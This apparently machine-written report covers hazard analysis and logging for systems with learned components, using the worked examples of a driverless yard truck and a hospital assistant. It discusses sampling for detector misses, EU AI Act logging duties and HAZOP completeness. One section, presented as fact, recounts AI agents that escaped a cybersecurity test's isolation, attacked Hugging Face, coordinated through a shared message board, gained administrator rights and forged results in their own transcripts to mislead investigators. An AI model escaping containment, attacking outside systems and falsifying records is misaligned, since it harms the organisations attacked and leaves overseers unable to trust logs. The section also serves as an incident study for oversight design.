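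*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI share the work, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to satisfy the EU's logging rule, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercises. A regulator may read the law differently, but the hospital still has a practical reason to log how staff review the system's output. If a doctor approves a letter and six tests two seconds after the screen opens, the recorded times show that she cannot have read them. A long interval is much weaker evidence that she did read them, since she may have been on the telephone.

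### Misses that leave no entry

If the truck saves a clip only when its detector reports a person, the log will contain no clips of the people the detector missed. It will contain every false alarm, so the detector's main fault will appear to be stopping the truck too often.

A random sample avoids this if chance selects the moments and the detector has no part in it. The truck could save 1 per cent of its operating time, or six minutes of a ten-hour shift, and a reviewer could then look for people. On average, that covers 1 per cent of the fleet's 200 daily encounters, or two a day. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the expected number of misses in the sample is:

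200 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.002 a day, or one in 500 days

The fleet would miss about 100 people in those 500 days. The reviewer would expect to see one of those misses, but there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that she would see none. She would need just over four years to collect the 3,000 encounters without a miss that the design intent requires. If the developers retrain the model every three months, she would see only about 180 encounters with each version. Even if she saw no misses among them, that version's miss rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent.

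The same sample is much better at revealing a bad detector. At the rates in the invented test, the fleet misses about four people a day, one in daylight and three at night, so a 1 per cent sample would contain a miss about every 25 days. The committee can find misses sooner by sampling more heavily where it expects them. With 1 per cent of daytime encounters and 10 per cent of night ones, the reviewer would see 3.8 encounters a day, less than twice as many as before, and find a miss about every three days. To estimate the total, she would count each daytime miss as 100 and each night miss as 10, so the log must record the sampling rate for every clip.

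A second sensor can check the camera all the time. In an earlier invented test, a lidar detected 18 of the 30 people the camera had missed. If that share held and the truck saved a clip whenever the lidar reported a person and the camera did not, a camera that missed one person in 1,000 would produce a logged miss about every eight days. The log would omit anyone both sensors missed, as happened with 12 of the 30 people in the test. If it collected six misses in 50 days, or 10,000 encounters, dividing by 60 per cent would give an estimate of ten misses, or one in 1,000. However, a test on 30 people leaves the lidar's share somewhere between about 41 and 77 per cent, so the true number could easily be anything from 8 to 15.

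| Remedy | Finds a one-in-1,000 miss | Reviewer's work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of operating time | Every 500 days | Two encounters a day | People the reviewer cannot see in the images either |
| Random 10% | Every 50 days | 20 encounters a day | The same people |
| Lidar disagrees with camera | About every 8 days | Every unmatched lidar report, including false ones | People both sensors miss |
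| Reports from the yard | Unpredictable | Little | Misses that nobody noticed or reported |

Reports from people in the yard give no reliable rate, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported. They can still reveal failures that neither sensor records, such as a truck that stopped correctly and then set off towards the second of two people. The best arrangement for the truck is probably to use the lidar to find most of the misses, a small random sample to check what the lidar leaves out, and reports for anything unexpected. If the lidar can also apply the brakes, the log must show which sensor applied them. Otherwise the detector could get steadily worse without anyone noticing, because the trucks would still stop safely.

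### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A similar selection problem arose in a 2026 investigation of AI agents. In July, agents escaped their isolation during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

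The agents had used a shared software store as a message board. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web domain. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, from which they drew 100 messages at random. They judged that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for matches the search had overlooked, it concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

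OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they showed signs of an intrusion. When the investigators traced messages again, the agents in the enlarged set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Like the truck's lidar, the board was a separate record that people could use to measure what the first one lacked. Without it, the investigators would have struggled to tell that most of the activity was missing.

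With both records, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it. The transcripts also included the agents' written reasoning, from which the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

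The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them and check the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Three agents seemed to have discovered a technique before the one that announced it, but the investigators could not rule out a timing error. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the software containers in which the agents ran had reset.

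The agents had also tampered with the records. Some edited the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. Others took over the process that carried out their commands and made it return false results, which did enter the transcripts. The investigators found such forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful forgery might have escaped notice. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but could not rule it out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

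A log is safer if the system under study cannot write to it, and safer still if the program that receives its output keeps a log of its own. At the hospital, the order program's log should be separate from the assistant's, and somebody should compare the two every week and investigate any order that appears in only one.

Comparing records from different organisations can also establish what happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches linked the two investigations. The hospital's log should contain the order number that the laboratory uses, so that the two sets of records can be matched. It should not contain passwords,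 because anyone who read the log could use them.

OpenAI had also given many of its agents the same credential for the software store. An access log that records only a shared credential cannot show which agent made a request. If three assistants in the hospital order tests through one account, the order program cannot identify which assistant placed each order, so each assistant needs its own account.

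Hugging Face was partly lucky in what it could recover. It retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Wijk and colleagues also used language models, and report that the models made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered some of the attacking agents, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A committee that has a language model read its logs should have a person read a random sample of the same entries.

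Good records are of little use if nobody acts on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The worksheet should therefore name someone to read each important field and state the value at which they must act. A single release of the brakes while the truck is moving should be enough to take it out of service.

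### Storage, privacy and access

Storage is probably the smallest problem. At half a megabyte a second, a truck's camera produces 18 GB of compressed video in a ten-hour shift, and six months of shifts would fit on one ordinary hard disk. The yard could keep everything for 30 days, to give people time to report a near miss, and after that keep only the random clips, sensor disagreements, stops and reported incidents.

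The people in the video may object to being recorded, and so may the supervisor. If her manager uses the log to judge her work, she may learn to wait five seconds and press "resume" without looking at the lane, and the field will no longer measure whether she checks. The yard should agree in writing with its workers that it will use the log only for safety. Reviewers can work from copies with blurred faces, but the yard should keep the originals under tighter access controls, because the detector might respond differently to a blurred image.

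In the hospital, the log can refer to a patient's documents instead of copying them. Each reference must include the document's version, because otherwise an investigator may open a letter that someone has corrected since the assistant read it. The ISO/IEC draft calls for organisations to explain any limits that privacy places on the log, so a committee will at least know what the log omits.

To expose tampering, the logging software can attach to each entry a code calculated from that entry and the one before. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code, and will still be caught if the yard sends the latest code to an outside auditor every night. The codes do not reveal events that the software never recorded. A routine entry every minute would help, because a gap would show that the log had stopped. The ISO/IEC draft also requires the documentation to specify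 what the system does when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. Stopping the whole fleet for a gap of a few minutes seems excessive, but no truck should begin a shift without a working log.

The committee needs the log entries themselves, because a monthly summary contains only what its author chose to count. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each data set. They returned to its offices twice as they learned what was missing. If the detector's supplier stores the truck's log, the contract should let the committee draw its own random sample.

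### Duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these records: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies from the same postponed dates as the documentation duties. The three purposes don't specify which fields to record, so the developers of a truck could satisfy them with quite different logs.

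Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor its operation. If the yard deleted its reviewed clips after six months, the sampling calculation implies that it would usually lose the evidence of one rare miss before it found the next. The yard should keep the reviewed sample at least until the committee has replaced the occurrence scores that depend on it.

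Two standards should eventually fill in the detail. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes EN 18229-1 as the European standard intended to support the Act's logging rules, with ISO/IEC 24970 as a reference for it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the ISO/IEC text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists the ISO/IEC standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still shows the European version as a final draft.

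The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and changes in the model's performance. An ordinary miss might set off none of them, since the image could look normal and the software could run without error. The draft also allows scheduled and continuous logging, so a committee can add random clips and still follow it. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, which is a good reason to revise the list of fields after the first few months.

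### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), requires cars that keep their lane automatically to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records events such as switching the automated system on or off, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. Such recorders are meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver (Doherty, 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*).

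TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* adds that the data must last for a defined period, authorised people must be able to retrieve it in a standard format, and the system must prevent tampering and protect personal information. Those rules would suit the yard truck, although the regulation does not cover that kind of vehicle. UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that UNECE's vehicle regulators endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025 and were discussing how to include them in a broader regulation on automated driving.

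The list of events works well for deciding whether the driver or the car was in control, which is often the main dispute after a crash. It would be a poor way to measure how often a car fails to detect people. A car that never detects a pedestrian won't begin an emergency manoeuvre to avoid them, so if the pedestrian jumps clear, the recorder may contain nothing about the encounter.

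## Closing actions, repeating the study and judging whether it was adequate

Many rows of the yard truck's worksheet end in an action, which protects people only once someone carries it out. Gyenes describes a site where management received findings that might have helped prevent a later incident, but nobody followed them up. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists both neglected actions and wrongly declined ones among ten common faults in hazard analyses.

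### One row from finding to closure

In one row, for example, the detector never reports a mechanic in the lane at night. Model 14, the version in the invented test, missed 30 of 200 people. The developer proposes to "retrain with more data", adds 5,000 night images, trains model 15 and marks the action as done.

But the committee was concerned about missed people, and adding images doesn't show that the detector now finds them. Suppose model 15 misses 10 of 200 new people, or 5 per cent. That is a third of the old rate, but the fleet meets about 20 people a night, so it would still miss about one a night. The committee should therefore write the closing test into the action: 3,000 independent night encounters without a failure, with people who do not appear in the training images, and no rise in the daytime miss rate. A detector that misses 5 per cent of people has a 64 per cent chance of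 failing this test on the first night (1 − 0.95^20). A much better detector would need 150 nights to pass, at 20 encounters a night, and the action stays open until then.

A stop sensor that works independently of the detector may be the stronger action. Suppose the yard fits a laser scanner that applies the brakes itself whenever anything solid is within 5 m of the truck. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a person, and retraining the detector doesn't affect it. The truck must be slow enough to stop within the scanner's range. At 2.5 m/s it takes 1.5 seconds and 2.5 m to stop, and somebody walking towards it covers another 2.25 m in that time. The total is 4.75 m, just within the scanner's 5 m range.

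The test also takes 30 nights instead of 150. The test engineer switches the detector off and stages 600 night encounters, using dummies in the clothes, postures and weather in which the detector missed people. If the truck stops every time, the scanner probably misses at most 0.5 per cent of such people. The detector misses at most about 20 per cent of people at night, so both fail in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 (0.20 × 0.005).

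The scanner will stop the truck for loose tarpaulins, and if it sweeps a single plane near the ground, it can miss a driver standing on a trailer step. The yard also has to keep it clean and test it regularly. Retraining is still worth doing, but as a second action with its own row.

The entry in the hazard log could look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 3 March: model 14 does not report a mechanic in the lane at night; 30 of 200 missed |
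| Derived safety requirement | At night, truck stops without touching the person in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, whether or not the detector reports them |
| Interim measure | From 3 March, no truck enters a lane at night while anyone is on foot there |
| Action | Fit independent scanner; limit night speed to 2.5 m/s |
| Owner and date | Brake engineer (name and post); 30 June |
| Evidence needed | 600 staged night encounters, detector off, no contact |
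| Result | 14 June: 600 stops in 600; report gives scanner settings and brake software version |
| Checked by | Test engineer, who did not install the scanner |
| Remaining risk | Up to 1 failure in 1,000 encounters; people above the beam; people who step out at close range |
| Decision | Operations director, 28 June: accepts for open lanes only; interim measure stays beside parked trailers |
| Objection | Speaker for people in the yard wants the ban kept everywhere; director's written reply attached |

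The director has a real decision to make. With 20 people a night, 1 failure in 1,000 encounters could mean seven failures a year, and a director who reads that figure may well keep part of the ban. The log should also distinguish "done", when the owner has finished, from "closed", when someone else has checked the evidence and the director has decided.

Deadlines from the process industries are too long for a learned component. *In Depth Exploration of PHA* (Geiger, 2024), a set of training slides for Californian inspectors, gives companies two and a half years, or until a plant's next major shutdown, to resolve an action. That makes sense when a fitter has to empty a vessel first. But if the truck's developers retrain the detector every three months, they could use ten versions of it in the yard in that time. The slides also require companies to keep the analysis for the life of the process,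 a rule that would suit the truck well.

### What reopens the study

The committee should agree on the triggers while it still meets, and name someone to watch for each:

| Trigger | Example in the yard | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers add night images | Compare old and new versions person by person; review rows for the detector and everything that uses its output |
| New data source | A second labelling firm starts work | Review the collection and labelling steps |
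| Changed operating domain | Trucks start to work in snow | Review every node for the new conditions before the first trip |
| Supplier's update | Camera firmware changes the exposure | Treat as a new model until tests show otherwise |
| Drift | Visitors' clothes or the number of walkers change over months | Compare logs with the worksheet; review affected rows |
| Incident matching no row | Truck drags a loose strap that catches a man's foot | Add the row, then look for others of its kind |

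Drift is the hardest to notice because it is gradual, so a numerical limit helps. Under the logging arrangement described earlier, a detector that meets its design intent produces about one logged disagreement with the lidar every eight days. Four or more in eight days would occur by chance only 2 per cent of the time, so the committee could meet when that happens. This limit would cause about one false alarm a year, which seems acceptable.

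*HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes an ExxonMobil petrochemical unit whose towers had safety valves that vent to the open air, so overfilling a tower could release a cloud of flammable vapour. An earlier assessment had rated this risk low. The team found in the logs that the high-level alarm on the worst tower had gone off 14 times since that assessment. Problems with the steam supply were causing two or three unplanned shutdowns a year, each followed by a restart, when overfilling is most likely. The assumed frequency was about ten times too low, and the team raised the risk to medium for all eight similar towers. Meanwhile, staff had reduced tests of the alarm from several a year to one every three or four years. None of these were design changes, so a team that repeated the study only when the design changed would have missed them.

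### Full repeat or review of changes

In a full repeat, the committee works through every node from scratch. In a review, it examines only what has changed and the nodes that the change can affect. Kenny calls ExxonMobil's version a "Delta HAZOP" and reports that it halves the meeting time but takes longer to prepare. In the first two Delta HAZOPs at one site, the teams made about half as many comments as he would expect from a full HAZOP, but more of them concerned serious risks. He based this comparison on similar units, not the same ones.

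A review also repeats the earlier team's omissions, as Kenny acknowledges. ExxonMobil therefore allows a review only after at least two full studies, and only if nearly all their findings have been resolved and every later modification has been under formal control. It also recommends alternating reviews with full studies. The yard truck would not qualify for a review for some time. A new committee that went straight to reviews would be checking changes against a worksheet that nobody had searched for gaps.

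Changing a learned component can affect nodes other than its own. A retrained detector, for example, affects the brake controller if the new version loses track of people for longer, and the supervisor if it causes more unnecessary stops. To find the affected nodes, the committee should follow the component's output until it reaches a part whose behaviour the change cannot alter.

Frequent updates can soon demand more time than committee members can give. The truck's full HAZOP took 240 person-hours, so repeating it for four retrainings a year would take 960. Doing one full study and three shorter reviews would take 384, if each review needed eight people for two three-hour sessions. If the developers released a version every week, even the reviews would take about 2,500 hours a year, more than one person's full-time job. Members would stop attending, or approve each version without reading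 the results. For comparison, Wu and Lind (2017) give five or six hours for one engineering drawing and six to eight weeks for a major new refinery unit in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*. A study that long is practical for a refinery because the unit isn't replaced every week.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a partial solution for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. In its guidance on software that uses AI, the FDA says the plan should contain a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The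 changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The truck's committee could write a similar plan and study it once as its own node. The plan might let developers retrain on more images from the same yard and camera if the new version passes a fixed set of tests and the old one can be restored within an hour. A new camera, a different threshold or a second yard would still go to the committee.

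Reusing the same test images for every version would make the scores too high, so the test engineer has to keep replacing them. The plan must also compare each version with the one the committee originally studied. If it only limited each version to missing 5 per cent more people than its predecessor, the tenth update could miss 63 per cent more than the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule.

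Unlike an FDA reviewer, who does not work for the manufacturer, the yard's committee may be approving a plan for its own colleagues. Someone outside the project should therefore check a few of the pre-approved updates each year.

### How an assessor can check the study

The assessor should come from outside the committee and visit the yard at night. Kenny's team discovered only on a site visit that the high-level alarm was connected so low on the tower that the connection lay within the normal measuring range, so operators might have got used to ignoring the alarm.

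She starts by tracing rows back to records. From a worksheet of 300 rows, she takes every row with a severity of 9 or 10 and a random 30 of the rest. If one in ten of those other rows had no supporting record, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the 15 per cent night miss rate, she should be able to find the test report, the model version and the 30 images. She then traces records to rows, because tracing only from the worksheet can't reveal what the committee left out. For example, she takes the developers' record of 900 deleted images from rainy nights and looks for them in the worksheet.

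Next she compares the attendance sheets with the nodes. If the data and labelling lead missed the session on the detector, she asks who answered the questions about doubtful shapes. She also checks the session times, because a committee that completed 150 rows in three hours spent an average of 72 seconds on each, barely long enough to read it aloud.

Identical scores and copied causes are warning signs, but they can have a legitimate explanation. For example, 45 of 60 rows may have a detection score of 4 because they all depend on the same lidar. But if "insufficient training data" appears as the cause in 30 rows, the members probably stopped thinking. The assessor can ask two members separately how they arrived at one of the scores. She should also look for a cluster of risk priority numbers just below the company's limit for action.

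A harder test is to check the worksheet against known incidents. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank to evaluate four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA. For the truck, the assessor could gather 20 incidents from other yards that the committee never saw. Before opening the worksheet, she writes down that a match must have the same deviation, a cause that fits and the right consequence. Otherwise, a row such as "detector fails" would match almost any incident. If 13 of the 20 match, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent, so the seven that don't match are more useful than the percentage. They may all involve towing, for instance, which the committee never discussed.

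Finally, she compares the predicted rates with the logs. A detector that just meets its design intent should produce about six logged misses in 50 days, and would produce twelve or more by chance only 2 per cent of the time. An empty log should worry her too, because it would occur by chance only about 1 time in 400, and a broken logger is a more likely explanation than a perfect detector.

The assessor's findings determine the next study. *Auditing PHA Quality* (2023) advises leaders to judge the previous analysis before revalidating it: they can update a sound one, and may be able to retrofit one that lacks a few critical elements. A clean report from the assessor is still limited evidence that the study was adequate. In the second of Gyenes's cases, both internal and external auditors missed flaws in a chemical plant's hazard identification before a major incident.

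### Hazards that HAZOP teams missed

The process industries have some direct evidence of how much a HAZOP can miss. In *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator*, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026) gave eight teams the same drawing of a vessel that separates gas, oil and water. Three experts, each with over 12 years' experience, used an industry checklist to agree on 54 valid hazard scenarios. Each team found between 13 and 19 of them (24 to 35 per cent), and the average was 29 per cent.

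| Deviation and cause | Teams that recorded it |
|---|---|
| Pressure too high because an outlet is blocked | 8 of 8 |
| Liquid overflows because a liquid outlet is blocked | 5 |
| Gas escapes through a liquid outlet because level control fails | 4 |
| Leak caused by vibration | 3 |
| Leak caused by corrosion | 0 |
| Temperature too high because of a hot inlet flow | 0 |

Of 18 such combinations, no team recorded eight. Teams whose leaders had more experience tended to find more, but there were only eight leaders.

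The average of 29 per cent probably exaggerates the problem. The experts counted a scenario separately for each deviation and consequence, so the failure of one valve on the water pump's outlet appears four times in their list. A team that listed it once could have understood the hazard and still lost three points. The experts also started from a checklist of deviations, which makes it easier to be thorough. Even so, eight teams left out corrosion, a well-known cause of leaks.

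Other results vary widely. Mukharror and colleagues cite a 1982 study of a distillation unit in which a HAZOP identified 22 per cent of the scenarios. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that studies done after an incident commonly find that the analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios. Such studies begin with accidents, so they tend to omit hazards that a team found and the company then controlled.

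The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports much better figures. It had pairs of equally expert teams study the same units at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed only 5 per cent of the major scenarios that the other found. However, the consultancy makes its living by leading such studies, and it gives few details of the experiments. More importantly, comparing two teams cannot reveal what both missed. If Mukharror and colleagues had compared their teams only with each other, they would not have noticed the corrosion.

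### Criticisms of the method, and replies

Primatech, another process-safety firm, summarises a critique by Paul Baybutt. Baybutt's criticisms include the limits of the guide words, the lack of guidance on finding causes, and the difficulty of considering several deviations at once. The last is serious for the truck because a dirty lens, a failed lamp and a mechanic in dark overalls might each be tolerable alone, but together they hide him completely. The detector's 240 combinations of guide word, parameter and situation form 28,680 pairs, which would take over 1,400 hours to study at three minutes each. A committee can reasonably study only the pairs likely to occur together, such as rain with a dirty lens.

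Process Improvement Institute replies that HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios if companies do it properly, and blames most omissions on teams that study only normal operation. It says 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work, and that more than 80 per cent of the studies it has audited do not cover this work properly. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) claims that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards in non-routine work.

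Accident investigations partly support the reply. Wu and Lind reproduce a list of 17 ways in which a HAZOP can go wrong, 12 of them illustrated by cases from the US Chemical Safety Board. At BP's Texas City refinery, the analysts ignored start-up and relied on alarms that did not work. In another case, an emergency power supply was missing from the drawing. The list has no case for "inherent method limitation", but this doesn't show that the method has no such limitation, because investigators can identify an omission from a drawing much more easily than a thought that the guide words never prompted.

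The complaint about non-routine work applies to the truck study, because its committee mostly considered trucks driving along marked lanes. It should also study restarting after a power cut, towing a broken truck, washing the camera and loading a new model during a shift.

The reply is also hard to refute, because anyone can say after an accident that the team didn't do the study properly. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, argued that criticism of safety analyses lacked a sound basis because researchers had rarely evaluated the methods. Much of the praise could be faulted for the same reason. Pasman and Rogers argue that companies must keep learning from near misses, since no study can guarantee that it has found every important scenario. They also say that operators usually have little insight into the HAZOP results for their own plant, and sometimes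 no access to them. Someone who has never seen the worksheet is unlikely to notice when an event matches none of its rows, so the yard supervisor should have a copy on her desk.

### Whether the studies reduce harm

No published study seems to show that a HAZOP or an FMEA reduced harm from a system with a learned component. The published trials count the hazards, causes or requirements that analysts found, or estimate how much new safeguards would lower a score. None compares injuries or accidents with and without the analysis.

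The indirect evidence from older industries is encouraging but has the same gap. Kenny reports that successive HAZOPs of the same refinery units uncovered less and less risk. This could mean that companies were fixing what the teams found, but it could also mean that similar teams kept overlooking the same things. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that teams identified safeguards better in later revalidations, but this finding is about the worksheets, not accidents.

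A direct trial would be very large. Suppose driverless trucks have one collision with a person per 100 truck-years, and a good study halves that. Researchers would need about 4,900 truck-years with the study and another 4,900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to persuade some companies to skip a recommended safety analysis.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment with planted faults. They could build a detector whose labels omit sitting people, whose threshold came from the test data and whose brake controller releases too early. Ten committees would examine the records using HAZOP, and ten others would spend the same number of hours examining the same records in an ordinary design review. Counting the faults each group found, and the fixes that worked in a simulator, would show whether the guide words and worksheets help well-informed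 people find and fix more faults, though it would not measure injuries.
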